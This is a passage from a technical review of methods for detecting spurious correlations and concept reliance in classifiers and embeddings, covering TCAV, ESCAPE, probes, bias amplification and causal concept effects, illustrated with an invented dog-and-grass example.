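To find out, Valentini and colleagues made five copies of the corpus with the words in random order and averaged the scores from the five. Shuffling leaves each word's frequency unchanged but removes any connection between a word and its neighbours, so a good measure should show no bias at any frequency. However, the average lean towards male words still grew with frequency under both algorithms. For words with more than about 10,000 occurrences, this lean was large compared with the variation between words of similar frequency. GloVe still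 gave the rarer words a female lean. The PMI gap did not clearly depend on frequency, although it leaned slightly male throughout.

The words on the male list occur about three times as often in Wikipedia as those on the female list. Valentini and colleagues suggest that the measures reflect this difference, since embeddings encode frequency as well as meaning. A frequent word might then lie closer to "he" than to "she" because "he" is more frequent. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, but it shows that the measure creates some bias itself, because the shuffled text had no gendered contexts left.

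The result doesn't justify using PMI for everything, because PMI counts only direct co-occurrences. It misses the relationship between two words that appear in similar contexts but never together, such as synonyms. Valentini and colleagues also used only English text and the algorithms' default settings.

The same kind of test works for any association score. An analyst can remove the association, changing nothing else, and check whether the score returns to its neutral value.

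### How ESCAPE makes the scores relative

Ahn and colleagues first align the activations of the photographs with those of the cut-out segments that define the concepts. From both sets, they subtract the mean of the photographs' activations, then divide by the photographs' standard deviation. Before this step, the two sets were so far apart that quite different concepts had almost the same cosine similarity with a photograph.

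They then compute the cosine between every photograph and every concept, and standardise the results within each photograph by subtracting that photograph's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. For the two invented photographs, this gives:

| Photograph | Fur | Grass | Cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: dog on grass | 1.22 | 0 | −1.22 |
| B: cat in a cage | 1.22 | −1.22 | 0 |

B now correctly ranks above A for "cage". But standardising within a photograph cannot change the order of its concepts, so fur is still at the top for both. Standardising also discards the size of the gaps between concepts. Fur was 0.10 ahead of the next concept in A and only 0.05 ahead in B, but its standardised score is the same in both.

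Fur still ranks first because its cosines are generally high, so the comparison must also account for each concept's mean. Centring by photograph and by concept subtracts the photograph's mean and the concept's mean from each cosine, then adds back the overall mean. For cage in B, this gives 0.45 − 0.45 − 0.525 + 0.575 = 0.05.

| Photograph | Fur | Grass | Cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: dog on grass | 0.025 | 0.025 | −0.05 |
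| B: cat in a cage | −0.025 | −0.025 | 0.05 |

Cage is now the top concept for B. Fur and grass tie for A, because both scored 0.30 higher in A than in B.

Ahn and colleagues don't explicitly centre by concept, but their alignment has much of the same effect. After alignment, the photographs' activations average 0, so their dot products with any concept vector also average 0, and no concept can have a high dot product with every photograph. Cosine divides each dot product by the length of the photograph's vector, so its average is only approximately 0. If A and B were the whole collection, alignment would give them opposite vectors, and the raw cosines in the example could not occur.

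Even after alignment, a photograph can score high on every concept. Cut-out patches probably differ from whole photographs in ways unrelated to the concept, and subtracting the photographs' mean leaves that difference in every concept vector. A close-up that resembles a patch would therefore score high on all the concepts. Standardising the scores within each photograph corrects this, so it is useful to do both. But neither step equalises the concepts' spread, so a concept whose cosines vary widely will rank first in more photographs than one whose cosines vary little.

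### From photographs to classes

ESCAPE next finds the top concept for each photograph. For each concept, it collects the photographs where that concept came first and ranks them by their standardised score. Ahn and colleagues call this the exclusive ranking, and they combine it with the ranking by raw cosine. The formula is the FREX score, from topic modelling, where it picks out words that are both frequent in a topic and exclusive to it:

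combined score = 1 / (w/E + (1 − w)/R).

E and R are a photograph's positions in the exclusive and raw rankings, each given as the share of photographs it equals or beats. The weight w on E is 0.2, so the raw ranking counts for more. A photograph at 0.9 in the raw ranking and 0.5 in the exclusive one scores 0.78, while one with the positions reversed scores 0.55. The formula is a weighted harmonic mean, so a very low position in either ranking can lower the score sharply. With R = 0.95 and E = 0.1, the score is 0.35.

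Because only the top concept is kept, photograph A will be missing from the exclusive ranking for grass if fur scores slightly higher than grass, even though the dog is standing on a lawn. The description of the method doesn't specify what position such a photograph should get, and a position near 0 would make its combined score almost 0. The result also depends on which other concepts the user has defined. Removing fur from the list would move A into the ranking for grass, with the same photograph and model.

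To compare classes, Ahn and colleagues add up the combined scores:

disparity = sum over dogs − sum over cats.

A positive disparity means the concept is more strongly associated with dogs, and a negative one means the same for cats. This interpretation works when the classes are the same size, but otherwise the disparity is biased towards the larger class. Suppose each photograph with a concept has a combined score of 0.9 and each photograph without it has 0.1. The second and third columns below show the total scores for the original collection and for the version with 45,000 extra cats, with the individual scores unchanged.

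| Concept | Disparity, 5,000 cats | Disparity, 50,000 cats | Difference between class averages, either version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 960 | −6,420 | 0.19 |
| Fur | 0 | −36,900 | 0 |

With the extra cats, grass appears to be associated with cats, and fur appears even more so, although fur has no association with either animal. Shuffling the labels at random would reveal the problem, because the disparity would still favour the larger class. Averaging the scores for each class instead of summing them would solve it.

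### The precision test

Ahn and colleagues compared the combined score with the raw cosine ranking on four sets of photographs: an original and a deliberately skewed set of cats and dogs, a set of faces, and Pascal VOC, which has 20 classes of animals and objects. For each concept, they took the 5 or 10 misclassified photographs with the highest scores and measured precision, the share that were associated with the concept. They report that the combined score did better overall.

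This supports using the score to find examples for a person to look at. It gives less support for using the disparity, which sums the scores of all the photographs, most of them far from the top of the list. Ahn and colleagues also didn't test the alignment, the standardisation and the weight of 0.2 separately, so the improvement could come mainly from one of them.

Their user study is encouraging, but it tests the whole tool. Eight of the 11 participants who used ESCAPE found the planted link between cages and cats, compared with 2 of the 11 who had only a table of errors and a list of images. For the link between grass and dogs, the figures were 7 and 1. The links with red or pink objects and with jeans or sky blue were weaker in the data, and hardly anyone in either group found them.

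### Testing with concept activation vectors

A cosine measures how much a photograph's activations resemble a concept, but the model might not use that resemblance to choose a class. Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), the method that *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* introduced, measures how the score for a class responds when the activations move slightly in the concept's direction. For a photograph x, this sensitivity is the directional derivative

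S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v.

Here f(x) is the photograph's activations, and h is the rest of the network, which turns them into a score for the class. The concept vector v is scaled to a length of 1. The gradient ∇h is the rate at which the class score changes with each activation. In the two-activation layer, if the gradient for dog were (0.5, −0.2), the sensitivity to the grass vector (0.6, 0.8) would be 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14. A step of 0.1 towards grass would raise the dog score by about 0.014.

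The TCAV score is the share of a class's photographs with a positive sensitivity, meaning that moving the activations towards the concept raises the class score. A TCAV score near 1 means this happens for nearly all the photographs, a score near 0 means it happens for almost none, and a score of 0.5 means the concept has no consistent effect.

Even a random set of pictures produces a vector, so the method includes a significance test. The analyst trains the concept vector many times, typically 500, with different random pictures as the negative examples, and uses a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. In one layer of an image classifier, the concept "dotted" scored high for zebras but failed the test. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes the test as a comparison with random vectors, which serve the same purpose as the shuffled text. A random vector should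 score 0.5 on average, because swapping the two random sets of pictures used to train it reverses the vector and the sign of every sensitivity.

With 500 repetitions, even a trivial effect can pass a significance test. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 between repetitions, an average of 0.52 is 4.5 standard errors from 0.5. The repetitions also reuse the same concept pictures, so they don't measure how much the result would change with another set of 30 photographs of grass.

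*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* also tested TCAV where the right answer was approximately known. It trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them, using a different share of wrong captions for each network. Accuracy on pictures without captions showed how much each network relied on the picture itself. All four relied mainly on the picture to recognise cabs, and for cucumbers they relied on it more as the captions became less reliable. The TCAV scores followed this pattern closely. When 50 people were shown saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a prediction, they correctly judged whether the caption or the picture mattered more only 52% of the time, about as often as by guessing. This is good evidence for TCAV, but captions and pictures are easy to separate, unlike concepts such as grass and the outdoors.

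### Counting signs

TCAV uses only the sign of each sensitivity, so a barely positive value counts as much as a large one. Schnoor and colleagues show that this makes the score unstable for concepts with little influence. More examples make the concept vector more precise, but if the true sensitivity is 0, the estimate is still equally likely to be positive or negative. A score computed from a single photograph is then 0 or 1 at random.

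They replace the count with a smooth function of the sensitivity. In one version, each photograph contributes

Φ(S(x) / τ),

where τ is the standard error of its sensitivity and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at 0. A sensitivity half a standard error above 0 contributes 0.69 instead of 1. Under their assumptions, this is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive.

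The smooth version reduces the instability but doesn't remove it. If a concept has no influence on a photograph, the photograph's contribution is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, like a p-value when there is no effect. Its variance is 1/12, compared with 1/4 for the original method. With enough examples, even a tiny positive sensitivity will contribute almost 1, so the score measures certainty about the direction of the effect rather than its size. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) uses a magnitude version of TCAV that averages the sensitivities and compares the result with random images. An audit could report both figures, as it would report an odds ratio with its interval.

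### Vectors trained against a rival concept

Random pictures are a poor baseline for a concept that has a confounder. Suppose a classifier with the two-activation layer uses only the outdoor setting, so its gradient for dog is (1, 0). Its sensitivity to the grass vector (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6 for every photograph, so the TCAV score for grass is 1, even though the model ignores grass. The significance test would not detect this error, because every new set of random pictures would produce a grass vector with an outdoor component.

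A relative concept vector uses pictures of a chosen rival concept instead of random pictures. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* suggests it for related concepts such as dotted, striped and meshed textures, whose ordinary vectors overlap. For grass, the comparison pictures could be outdoor photographs without grass. Their average activation is (1, 0), and subtracting it from the average for the grass photographs gives (0, 1), which represents only grass. The classifier's sensitivity to this vector is 0, as it should be. This method controls for setting, as splitting the table by setting does.

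A sensitivity of exactly 0 is not positive, so the TCAV score would be 0, which normally means the concept counts against the class. In a real network, estimation error would scatter the sensitivities around 0, and the score could take almost any value. The adjusted vector is therefore more useful with a score that accounts for the magnitude of the sensitivities.

The choice of rival also affects what the result means. If cages lower the dog score and grass has no effect, a vector that contrasts grass with cages will still have a positive sensitivity, because moving towards grass also means moving away from cages. A relative score can show that moving from cages towards grass raises the dog score, but not that grass itself has any effect.

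Choosing the right rival concept requires knowing which concepts are mixed together. *ICON decomposition* (2026) gives an example from the CelebA face photographs, where beards and neckties appear almost exclusively on men. The two concept vectors point in nearly the same direction, so moving a generated face along the "necktie" direction also adds facial hair, such as a moustache. A model that relied only on beards could appear to rely on neckties.

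*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) found that probes identified concepts consistently when the correlation between pairs of concepts in the training data was at most 0.5, and got worse above that. In the same experiments, a type of sparse autoencoder was unaffected even by a perfect correlation. Grass and outdoors have a φ of 0.61 in the invented collection, which would be high enough to make a probe less reliable, although the threshold may well differ between models and datasets.

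### Accurate probes for the wrong feature

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) show in *Probing the Probes* that a probe can be accurate while tracking something other than the intended concept. Researchers often take a probe's accuracy as evidence that its vector represents that concept. The study covered 148 kinds of object, such as cars, dogs and buildings, in the activations of ResNet50, a widely used image classifier. For each kind, they trained a probe on 50 pictures with the object and 50 without, then tested it on another 100 of each, so guessing would be right half the time.

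They then ran each probe, for example the one for "horse", on more pictures without horses and collected 50 that it misclassified as containing one. They trained a second probe to separate these false positives from ordinary pictures without horses, so its training data included no pictures labelled as containing a horse. On the original task, the second probes averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the standard ones. The vectors from the two kinds of probe had an average cosine of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the vectors for "sink" and "toilet".

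Balancing the data did not prevent this, because having equal numbers of pictures with and without horses does not make pastures equally common in both sets. Images the researchers generated to match the standard vectors often included the object's surroundings, such as roads for cars, water for boats, and grass or hay for horses. The probe for "building" often relied on the upper corners of the picture, perhaps to detect sky.

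Comparing the two probes probably overstates the problem somewhat. The false positives are pictures that the first probe accepted, so a second probe trained to recognise them would tend to resemble the first, whatever the first had learned. Some of these pictures may also contain horses that the annotators missed.

A second experiment avoids this circularity. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of the test pictures with random ones that didn't contain the object. The accuracy of the standard probes fell from 83% to 55%, barely better than guessing. Pasted backgrounds look unnatural, which could explain part of the fall, but the accuracy of probes trained to match the object's outline fell only from 63% to 59%. However, these probes were less accurate than the standard ones on the original pictures, and training them requires an outline of the object in every training picture.

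Vectors made by subtracting averages did no better on the random backgrounds, at 54%. They worked well with few examples but hardly improved with more, because one unusual picture has little effect on an average. If 99 of 100 horses are on grass, the one on a beach barely moves the vector away from grass. A probe can adjust its boundary to fit that picture, so it benefits more from varied examples. The averaged segments in ESCAPE have a similar weakness, although cutting out the grass removes some of its surroundings. An expert using the tool found that the photographs with the highest scores for "cage" included floor rugs, tiles and leashes, which shared a striped or grid-like pattern.

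The vectors can still be informative. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues computed TCAV scores for "dog" on all 1,000 classes that ResNet50 can predict. Moving the activations towards "dog" raised the scores for dog breeds in about 70% of pictures, while most other classes stayed near the neutral 50%. But several late layers showed no clear peak for the dog breeds, and more training data helped only slightly. A probe's accuracy tends to rise in later layers, so choosing the layer with the most accurate probe can produce a worse concept vector. It is safer to test the probe on pictures that show the concept outside its usual surroundings, such as horses on beaches or dogs on sofas.

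## From an association in the data to a model that relies on it

An association in the data does not guarantee that a model relies on it. Counts can show that grass is associated with dogs, and a concept vector can show that a network represents grass, but the network may still recognise dogs by something else. Two models trained on the same data can also differ in what they use. Ravuru and Srivastava trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. In MNLI, the odds that a pair is a contradiction are about 8 times as high when one sentence has a word like "always" and the other has a word like "never". Rewording the sentences to remove this pattern lowered the probability that BERT gave to a contradiction by 10.1 percentage points. For RoBERTa, the effect was below 3 points, and the confidence interval included 0.

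A model can also rely on an association that is weak in the data. Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, studied classifiers for attributes of celebrity faces. "Pointy nose" and "smiling" were only weakly correlated in the training labels, but altering a face to lower the pointy-nose classifier's output also tended to change the smiling classifier's output. The classifiers for "male" and "big nose" showed little connection in the same test, although those labels were strongly correlated.

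A model can also learn an association during pretraining, its earlier training on a large general collection. It might still connect grass with dogs after further training on photographs in which the two have a lift of exactly 1.

Three invented classifiers for the collection of 10,000 photographs show what each measure of reliance can detect:

- The muzzle classifier recognises every animal by its face. It gives "dog" a probability of 1 for dogs and 0 for cats.
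- The setting classifier uses only the setting, and gives "dog" a probability of 0.8 outdoors and 0.3 indoors.
- The grass classifier uses only grass, and gives "dog" a probability of 0.8 with grass and 0.425 without it.

All three classifiers predict "dog" when the dog probability is above 0.5. For each, the average dog probability is 0.8 over the photographs with grass and 0.425 over the rest. The difference of 0.375 therefore does not show which classifier relies on grass.

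### Predictions compared with training frequencies

Bias amplification is the extent to which a model's predictions exaggerate an association in its training data. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, measured it for gender. Their score for an activity such as cooking is the share of its pictures that show a man:

b(cooking, man) = c(cooking, man) / [c(cooking, man) + c(cooking, woman)],

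where c is a count. Men did the cooking in 33% of the training pictures of cooking, but in only 16% of the model's predictions for new pictures. The mean amplification is

(1 / number of activities) × Σ [b in the predictions − b in the training data],

where the sum covers every pair of activity and gender with a training score above 1/2. Over 212 activities it was 0.050. For activities in which one gender had more than 70% of the training pictures, it was 0.072.

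The cut-off of 1/2 assumes that men and women are equally common. *Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) gives an example from MS-COCO, where men appear about 2.5 times as often as women. Men appear in 56% of the oven pictures, so the formula classifies ovens as linked to men. But men and ovens occur together in 1.03% of all pictures, while chance predicts 1.29%. The lift is therefore 0.80, and a lift below 1 means that ovens are linked to women. The model's predictions exaggerated this link by lowering men's share of the ovens by 10 percentage points, but the formula counted the change as a reduction in bias.

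The formula also doesn't show whether the model's object predictions or its gender predictions are at fault. Men's share of the keyboard pictures rose from 70% in the training data to 83% in the predictions. Among pictures that actually showed men, Wang and Russakovsky found that the model predicted keyboards less often than they occurred. Among pictures that actually showed keyboards, it predicted a man 78% of the time, compared with a true share of 70%, so the fault was in the gender predictions.

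Their replacement measures each direction separately. *DPA* (2024), which proposes a further measure of bias amplification, writes out the formula. From a concept to a class, the change for each pair is

Δ = P(predicted class | concept) − P(class | concept).

The measure adds Δ if the pair occurs together more often than expected by chance and subtracts it otherwise, then averages over all pairs. In the opposite direction, it compares how often the concept is predicted with how often it is present, given the class. The measure uses the co-occurrence rate expected by chance to decide whether an association is positive or negative, and the true frequencies to decide whether the model has exaggerated it.

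Wang and Russakovsky also covered up the people in the pictures. With the people fully hidden, amplification from gender to object fell from 0.0009 to −0.0051, as it should when the images no longer show anyone's gender. Amplification from object to gender rose from 0.0267 to 0.0491, because the model had to predict gender from the objects. The older measure, which combines the two directions, rose from 0.0101 to 0.0193, as if hiding gender had made the model more biased overall.

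The measured amplification also depends on the threshold for predicting a man. Zhao and colleagues' model predicted men in 75.6% of the MS-COCO pictures, although only 71.2% showed them. Adjusting the threshold to correct this lowered the older measure of amplification from 0.040 to 0.001. Most of the apparent amplification in that experiment seems to have come from the model predicting "man" too often overall, largely regardless of the objects in the picture.

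For grass and dog, the muzzle classifier has an amplification of 0. The setting and grass classifiers classify every photograph with grass as dog, so both have an amplification of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, even though the setting classifier ignores grass. A classifier can also rely on grass and have an amplification of 0. Suppose the grass classifier instead predicted dog at random, with probability 0.8 for photographs with grass and 0.425 for those without. Apart from random variation, it would reproduce the training frequencies and have no amplification. It would still use only grass, and would be right on only 54.5% of the photographs.

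### The same class with and without the concept

Another approach is to compare dogs on grass with other dogs, so that the true class is the same on both sides. The comparison can use the predicted probability:

ratio = mean dog probability for dogs on grass / mean dog probability for dogs elsewhere.

*Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* (2020) uses this kind of ratio to find categories that a classifier recognises mainly in their usual context. A ratio of 1 means the context makes no difference. The muzzle classifier's ratio is 1, and the grass classifier's is 0.8 / 0.425 = 1.88.

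The setting classifier has a ratio of 1.49 because 1,800 of the 3,400 dogs without grass are indoors. Comparing only outdoor dogs lowers its ratio to 1 and leaves the grass classifier at 1.88, so splitting the photographs by setting works here as it did for the counts. The ratio also has a ceiling, which would be 1.11 if dogs without grass had a mean probability of 0.9.

*Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* reports that standard classifiers do poorly when such categories appear outside their usual context. *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* (2021), a reproduction, confirms this for most of the animal attributes it lists. Average precision measures how well a model ranks pictures that have an attribute above those that don't. For "white", it was 86.3 when the attribute "ground" was also present and 27.5 when it was absent, close to the original 85.8 and 24.8. Results for individual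 pairs are less reliable. For example, "spots" originally scored 61.8 with "longleg" and 43.8 without it, but the reproduction found 42.6 and 46.9.

These gaps probably exaggerate the effect of context. A random ranking has an average precision about equal to the share of pictures with the attribute, so if few pictures show the attribute without its usual companion, the score for that case will be lower even for a model that ignores context.

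Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2024), in *Learning Robust Classifiers with Self-Guided Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, compare accuracy instead of probability. Their spuriousness score is

γ = tanh |ln(accuracy with the concept / accuracy without it)|,

with both accuracies computed within one class. The function tanh keeps the score between 0 and 1. If r is the ratio of the accuracies, the formula simplifies to |r² − 1| / (r² + 1). A classifier that recognises 98% of dogs on grass and 80% of other dogs scores 0.20 for grass and dog. If it recognises 60% of cats on grass and 95% of other cats, it scores 0.43 for grass and cat. The absolute value is there because a concept that causes errors is also a sign of trouble.

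The score has no correction for small groups. If the classifier missed two of the four dogs with frisbees and 15% of the other dogs, the frisbee would score 0.49, more than grass in either class. Zheng and colleagues set the score to 0 when one of the groups is empty, so the frisbee scores 0 for cats only because there are no photographs of cats with frisbees to test.

They also compute the score on the training data, which could hide the network's reliance on a concept. A network that has memorised its training photographs will classify nearly all of them correctly, with or without grass, so every score will be close to 0. Held-out photographs would be a better test, but a muzzle could still score high on them because dogs facing away from the camera are harder to recognise. The score measures only how much accuracy varies with a concept, so someone still has to decide whether the concept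 is core.

### Concepts compared with class weights

All these measures need photographs that show the class without the concept. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2024) avoids the need for them by examining the classifier's weights. Its method, BEE, starts from a model such as CLIP, which represents pictures and text as vectors in the same space, and adds a layer with one weight vector per class. Each vector starts as the embedding of the class's name. Training on labelled pictures then moves each vector, perhaps towards concepts that often accompany its class.

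BEE takes concepts from captions and uses a language model and a dictionary to remove those related to any class. It scores the remaining concepts by

score = w(class) · c − lowest value of w(any class) · c,

where w is a trained weight vector and c the embedding of the concept. Subtracting the lowest value corrects for concepts that are similar to every class, which is the problem that "fur" caused for raw cosines. It is a lenient baseline, though. In a dataset with 1,000 classes, a concept similar to 500 of them could score high for all 500.

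The score also doesn't measure how much of the association the training added. Suppose "grass" has a dot product of 0.24 with "dog" and 0.20 with "cat" before training, and 0.30 and 0.12 afterwards. The BEE score for dog is then 0.18, but 0.04 of that was present before training. Subtracting the score for the initial weights would separate the contribution of the new data from that of pretraining.

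Păduraru and colleagues checked some of the highest-scoring concepts with generated pictures. BEE had linked firemen to the ImageNet class "fire truck". The classifier recognised all 1,000 generated pictures of a peafowl alone. Of the pictures that also showed firemen, it recognised only 5.3% and labelled 93.4% as fire trucks. Adding shrimp to pictures of a Bernese mountain dog lowered accuracy from 99.8% to 10.6%, and the classifier labelled 37.2% of the pictures "American lobster".

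The fall in accuracy alone would be weak evidence, since any added object might distract from the animal or make it smaller. The rise in one particular wrong answer is harder to explain that way. But these few striking cases don't show how often a high BEE score means that the model relies on the concept.

Other models trained on ImageNet made similar errors. ResNet50 recognised only 30.1% of the peafowl with firemen, and Swin-B, the least affected of ten models in the main comparison, recognised 81.5%. These models don't use CLIP's embeddings, so Păduraru and colleagues think the links come mostly from ImageNet, though they say that formally separating the effects of ImageNet and CLIP's embeddings is still an open problem.

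The effect was much smaller on medical notes. The phrase "chest examination" scored high for the class "no finding". Adding it to every note raised the share of "no finding" notes that the classifier labelled correctly by 2.1 percentage points and lowered the share of "finding" notes it labelled correctly by 2.2 points.

### The top of a ranking

When a model ranks pictures for a query, there may be no class labels from which to compute accuracy. SPELUNKA, the tool that Parent and colleagues developed for this case, takes the things mentioned in the captions of up to 2,000 pictures and merges those with the same meaning. For each of these entities, it computes

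gap = share of top-ranked pictures with the entity − share of all pictures with it.

It then draws 1,000 bootstrap samples (random samples of the pictures, taken with replacement) and reports entities whose 95% interval excludes 0. The published graphs generally leave out shifts below 5 percentage points.

Parent and colleagues do not describe a correction for the number of entities tested. If 200 entities had no connection with the query, about 10 would pass the test by chance, although the 5-point minimum would remove some of them. For an entity in 10% of the pictures, with 100 pictures at the top of the ranking, the gap must reach about 6 points to pass a single test. With a Bonferroni correction for 200 entities, it would have to reach about 11 points.

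The check on a second collection of faces partly compensates for this. The shifts agreed in direction in 14 of 15 comparisons, which would happen by chance about once in 2,000 times if the comparisons were independent. They are not fully independent, because the 15 pairs of an entity and a model cover only 12 entities, and 7 of the pairs involve the same model. The one disagreement was for "smiling" in a CLIP model, which shifted by −8.7 points in one collection and +2.0 in the other. On average, the shifts shrank from about 8 points to about 6, as expected when researchers select the largest results from the first collection.

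Parent and colleagues' result that an imperfect captioner shrinks a gap but keeps its direction applies to the expected gap. An extended version allows for sampling error. With probability at least 1 − δ, the observed gap differs from its expected value by no more than

√[½ (1/k + 1/n) ln(4/δ)],

where k is the number of top-ranked pictures and n the number of all pictures. For k = 100, n = 2,000 and δ = 0.05, this is 15 percentage points. Only 2 of the 15 shifts in the first collection were larger than that. The bound is cautious, so smaller shifts may well be real, but the theorem doesn't guarantee their direction.

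More importantly, the captioner's error rates may differ between the top-ranked pictures and the whole set, and the proof doesn't account for this. Pictures that match a query well may be clearer and less cluttered, and so easier to caption. Suppose an entity is present in 30% of both the top-ranked pictures and the whole set, and the captioner never reports it by mistake. If the captioner detects 90% of cases in the top-ranked pictures and 60% in the whole set, the observed shares are 0.9 × 30% = 27% and 0.6 × 30% = 18%. This creates a false gap of 9 points, well above the 5-point minimum.

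The error can reverse a real association. If the true share at the top were 25%, the observed gap would be 0.225 − 0.18 = 0.045, although the true gap is −0.05. The bootstrap can't detect this, because every resample is drawn from the same faulty captions. Agreement with a second collection doesn't rule it out if the captioner makes the same errors there. Parent and colleagues got similar results with three captioning models, which is reassuring, but the three could share a weakness. Labelling a sample of both sets by hand would test the assumption directly.

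They also tested whether the entities could predict which pictures a model ranks in its top 5%. They took the entities with the largest gaps, measured how similar each picture's embedding was to each entity's embedding, and gave these similarities to a second classifier. AUROC is the probability that such a classifier scores a random top-ranked picture above a random other one, and guessing gives 0.5. With 16 entities, AUROC averaged 0.93 over six queries and ranged from 0.87 to 0.97. A method that clusters the pictures averaged 0.79 with the same number of features.

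A high AUROC is weaker evidence of spurious associations than it appears. The ranking and the similarities come from the same embeddings, so even 16 arbitrary words might predict the ranking fairly well. Comparing the results with those for random entities would show how much the choice of entities matters. Core concepts would also predict the ranking well, since similarity to "necklace" should help predict which pictures match "jewelry".

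A smaller experiment by Parent and colleagues is more convincing. They turned a random half of their television pictures grey and ranked all of them for the query "expensive". None of the top 20 was grey, which would happen by chance about once in a million tries. Removing the black-and-white direction from the query's vector brought the share of grey pictures back to about half. Because the grey pictures were chosen at random, greyness had no systematic link to the type of television, the room or anything else in the collection, so the model must have been responding to the greyness itself.

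### Changing the concept

This experiment works because the researchers changed the concept themselves. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019) gives the general definition:

CaCE(C, f) = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)].

Here f(I) is the classifier's output for an image I, and E is the average over images. The notation do(C = 1) means adding the concept to an image, rather than selecting images that already have it. In causal inference, the full expression is called the average treatment effect.

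It separates the setting classifier from the grass classifier, which none of the unadjusted comparisons did:

| Measure for grass and dog | Muzzle classifier | Setting classifier | Grass classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in mean dog probability, with and without grass | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Bias amplification | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Ratio of mean probabilities among dogs | 1 | 1.49 | 1.88 |
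| Spuriousness score for dog | 0 | 0.64 | 1 |
| Causal concept effect of grass | 0 | 0 | 0.375 |

The last row assumes that adding grass changes nothing else. Adding turf to a living room would leave the setting classifier's output at 0.3, but moving the animal to a park would raise it to 0.8. The effect therefore depends on how the images are generated, and the definition refers to a specified generation process.

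Cohen and colleagues use a generator that doesn't require anyone to name the concept in advance. An autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a short list of numbers and reconstructs it, provides the possible changes. The method moves these numbers in the direction that lowers one classifier's output, usually until it has fallen by 0.6. It then gives the new picture to the other classifiers and computes

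relative change = change in the other classifier's output / change in the first classifier's output.

A relative change near 1 means both outputs fall together, and one near 0 means the other classifier is unaffected. To check the method, Cohen and colleagues deliberately linked two classifiers by adding 0.3 times the output of an arched-eyebrows classifier to the output of a smiling classifier. In their example picture, the relative change for arched eyebrows rose from 0.01 to 0.97.

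It is less certain what changes in the generated picture. A smile widens the nose, so making the nose less pointy may also change the smile. The smiling classifier could then be responding correctly to the mouth. The link between "pointy nose" and "smiling" could therefore come from the shape of faces or from the autoencoder, and someone has to look at the pictures to find out which.

### How many associations survive the test?

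Ravuru and Srivastava's UNMASK combines a search for associations in text with an intervention on the trained model. A language model proposes surface patterns from examples shown without their labels, each written as a short program that checks whether a text has the pattern. It proposed 625 patterns for MNLI, and 172 remained after repairs and removing duplicates. Ravuru and Srivastava tested each pattern's association with each label using Fisher's exact test, controlled the false discovery rate and repeated the test on held-out examples. They kept the ten patterns that ranked highest on a combination of odds ratio, coverage and precision.

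They next examined the models' predictions on examples that have a pattern but not its usual label, the equivalent of cats on grass. All ten patterns passed this screening, because both BERT and RoBERTa predicted the usual label more often when the pattern was present.

For the causal test, a language model rewrote the examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. A program checked that the pattern was gone, and a second language model checked that the label still applied. The tested model counted as relying on a pattern if removing the pattern significantly lowered the model's probability for the associated label. Ravuru and Srivastava applied the same procedure to toxic comments and film reviews.

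| Texts | Model | Patterns tested | Patterns relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | BERT | 10 | 9 |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | RoBERTa | 10 | 6 |
| Online comments (CivilComments) | BERT | 10 | 10 |
| Online comments (CivilComments) | RoBERTa | 10 | 10 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | BERT | 5 | 0 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | BERT | 8 | 0 |

Four patterns seemed to mislead RoBERTa in the screening but failed the causal test, so even a comparison restricted to the informative cases can overstate how much a model relies on a pattern.

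A model may rely on a pattern even when the pattern fails the test. The pattern with the highest odds ratio in MNLI, 10.01, has "always", "all" or "every" in the first sentence and "never", "none" or "no" in the second. It failed the test for both models, and Ravuru and Srivastava cite it as evidence that a strong association doesn't guarantee reliance. But they report an average fall of 7.4 percentage points for it, close to the 7.9 points for negation words, which passed. The pattern occurs in only about 1% of contradictions, so there were probably too few examples to reach significance. RoBERTa's near-zero effects for three other patterns are better evidence for their claim.

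In the film reviews, the patterns were words such as "excellent" and "terrible", and removing them changed the predicted probability by less than 1 point on average. Each edit had to preserve the review's sentiment, so the rewritten text must still have expressed praise or blame in some other way. The result shows that BERT doesn't depend on those particular words, but it may well depend on words of praise in general.

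The edits can also change more than intended. When several patterns occurred in the same text, the default procedure removed them together, so the effect of each may be overstated. When Ravuru and Srivastava removed one pattern at a time from the comments, interjections no longer had a significant effect on BERT. They also audited 100 accepted edits, of which 94 had kept the correct label. A useful baseline would be an edit that changes as many words but leaves the pattern in place, because rewording alone might lower a model's confidence.

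A pattern can pass the test without being spurious. In the comments, removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect, lowering BERT's probability of "toxic" by 66.8 points. Removing terms for race or ethnicity lowered it by 46 to 52 points. The model relied on both kinds of word, but only the second pattern is spurious, because mentioning an ethnic group doesn't make a comment toxic.

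## Debiasing by reweighting or rebalancing the training data

A classifier learns to use grass to recognize dogs because grass predicts the dog class in its training photographs. Debiasing tries to reduce this reliance. One way is to weight some photographs more than others, discard some, or add new ones until grass no longer predicts the class.

### Weights that are the inverse of lift

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, were concerned with records of past decisions, such as hiring, that had favoured one group of people. Their method, reweighing, gives every training example the weight

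W = P(concept) × P(class) / P(concept, class).

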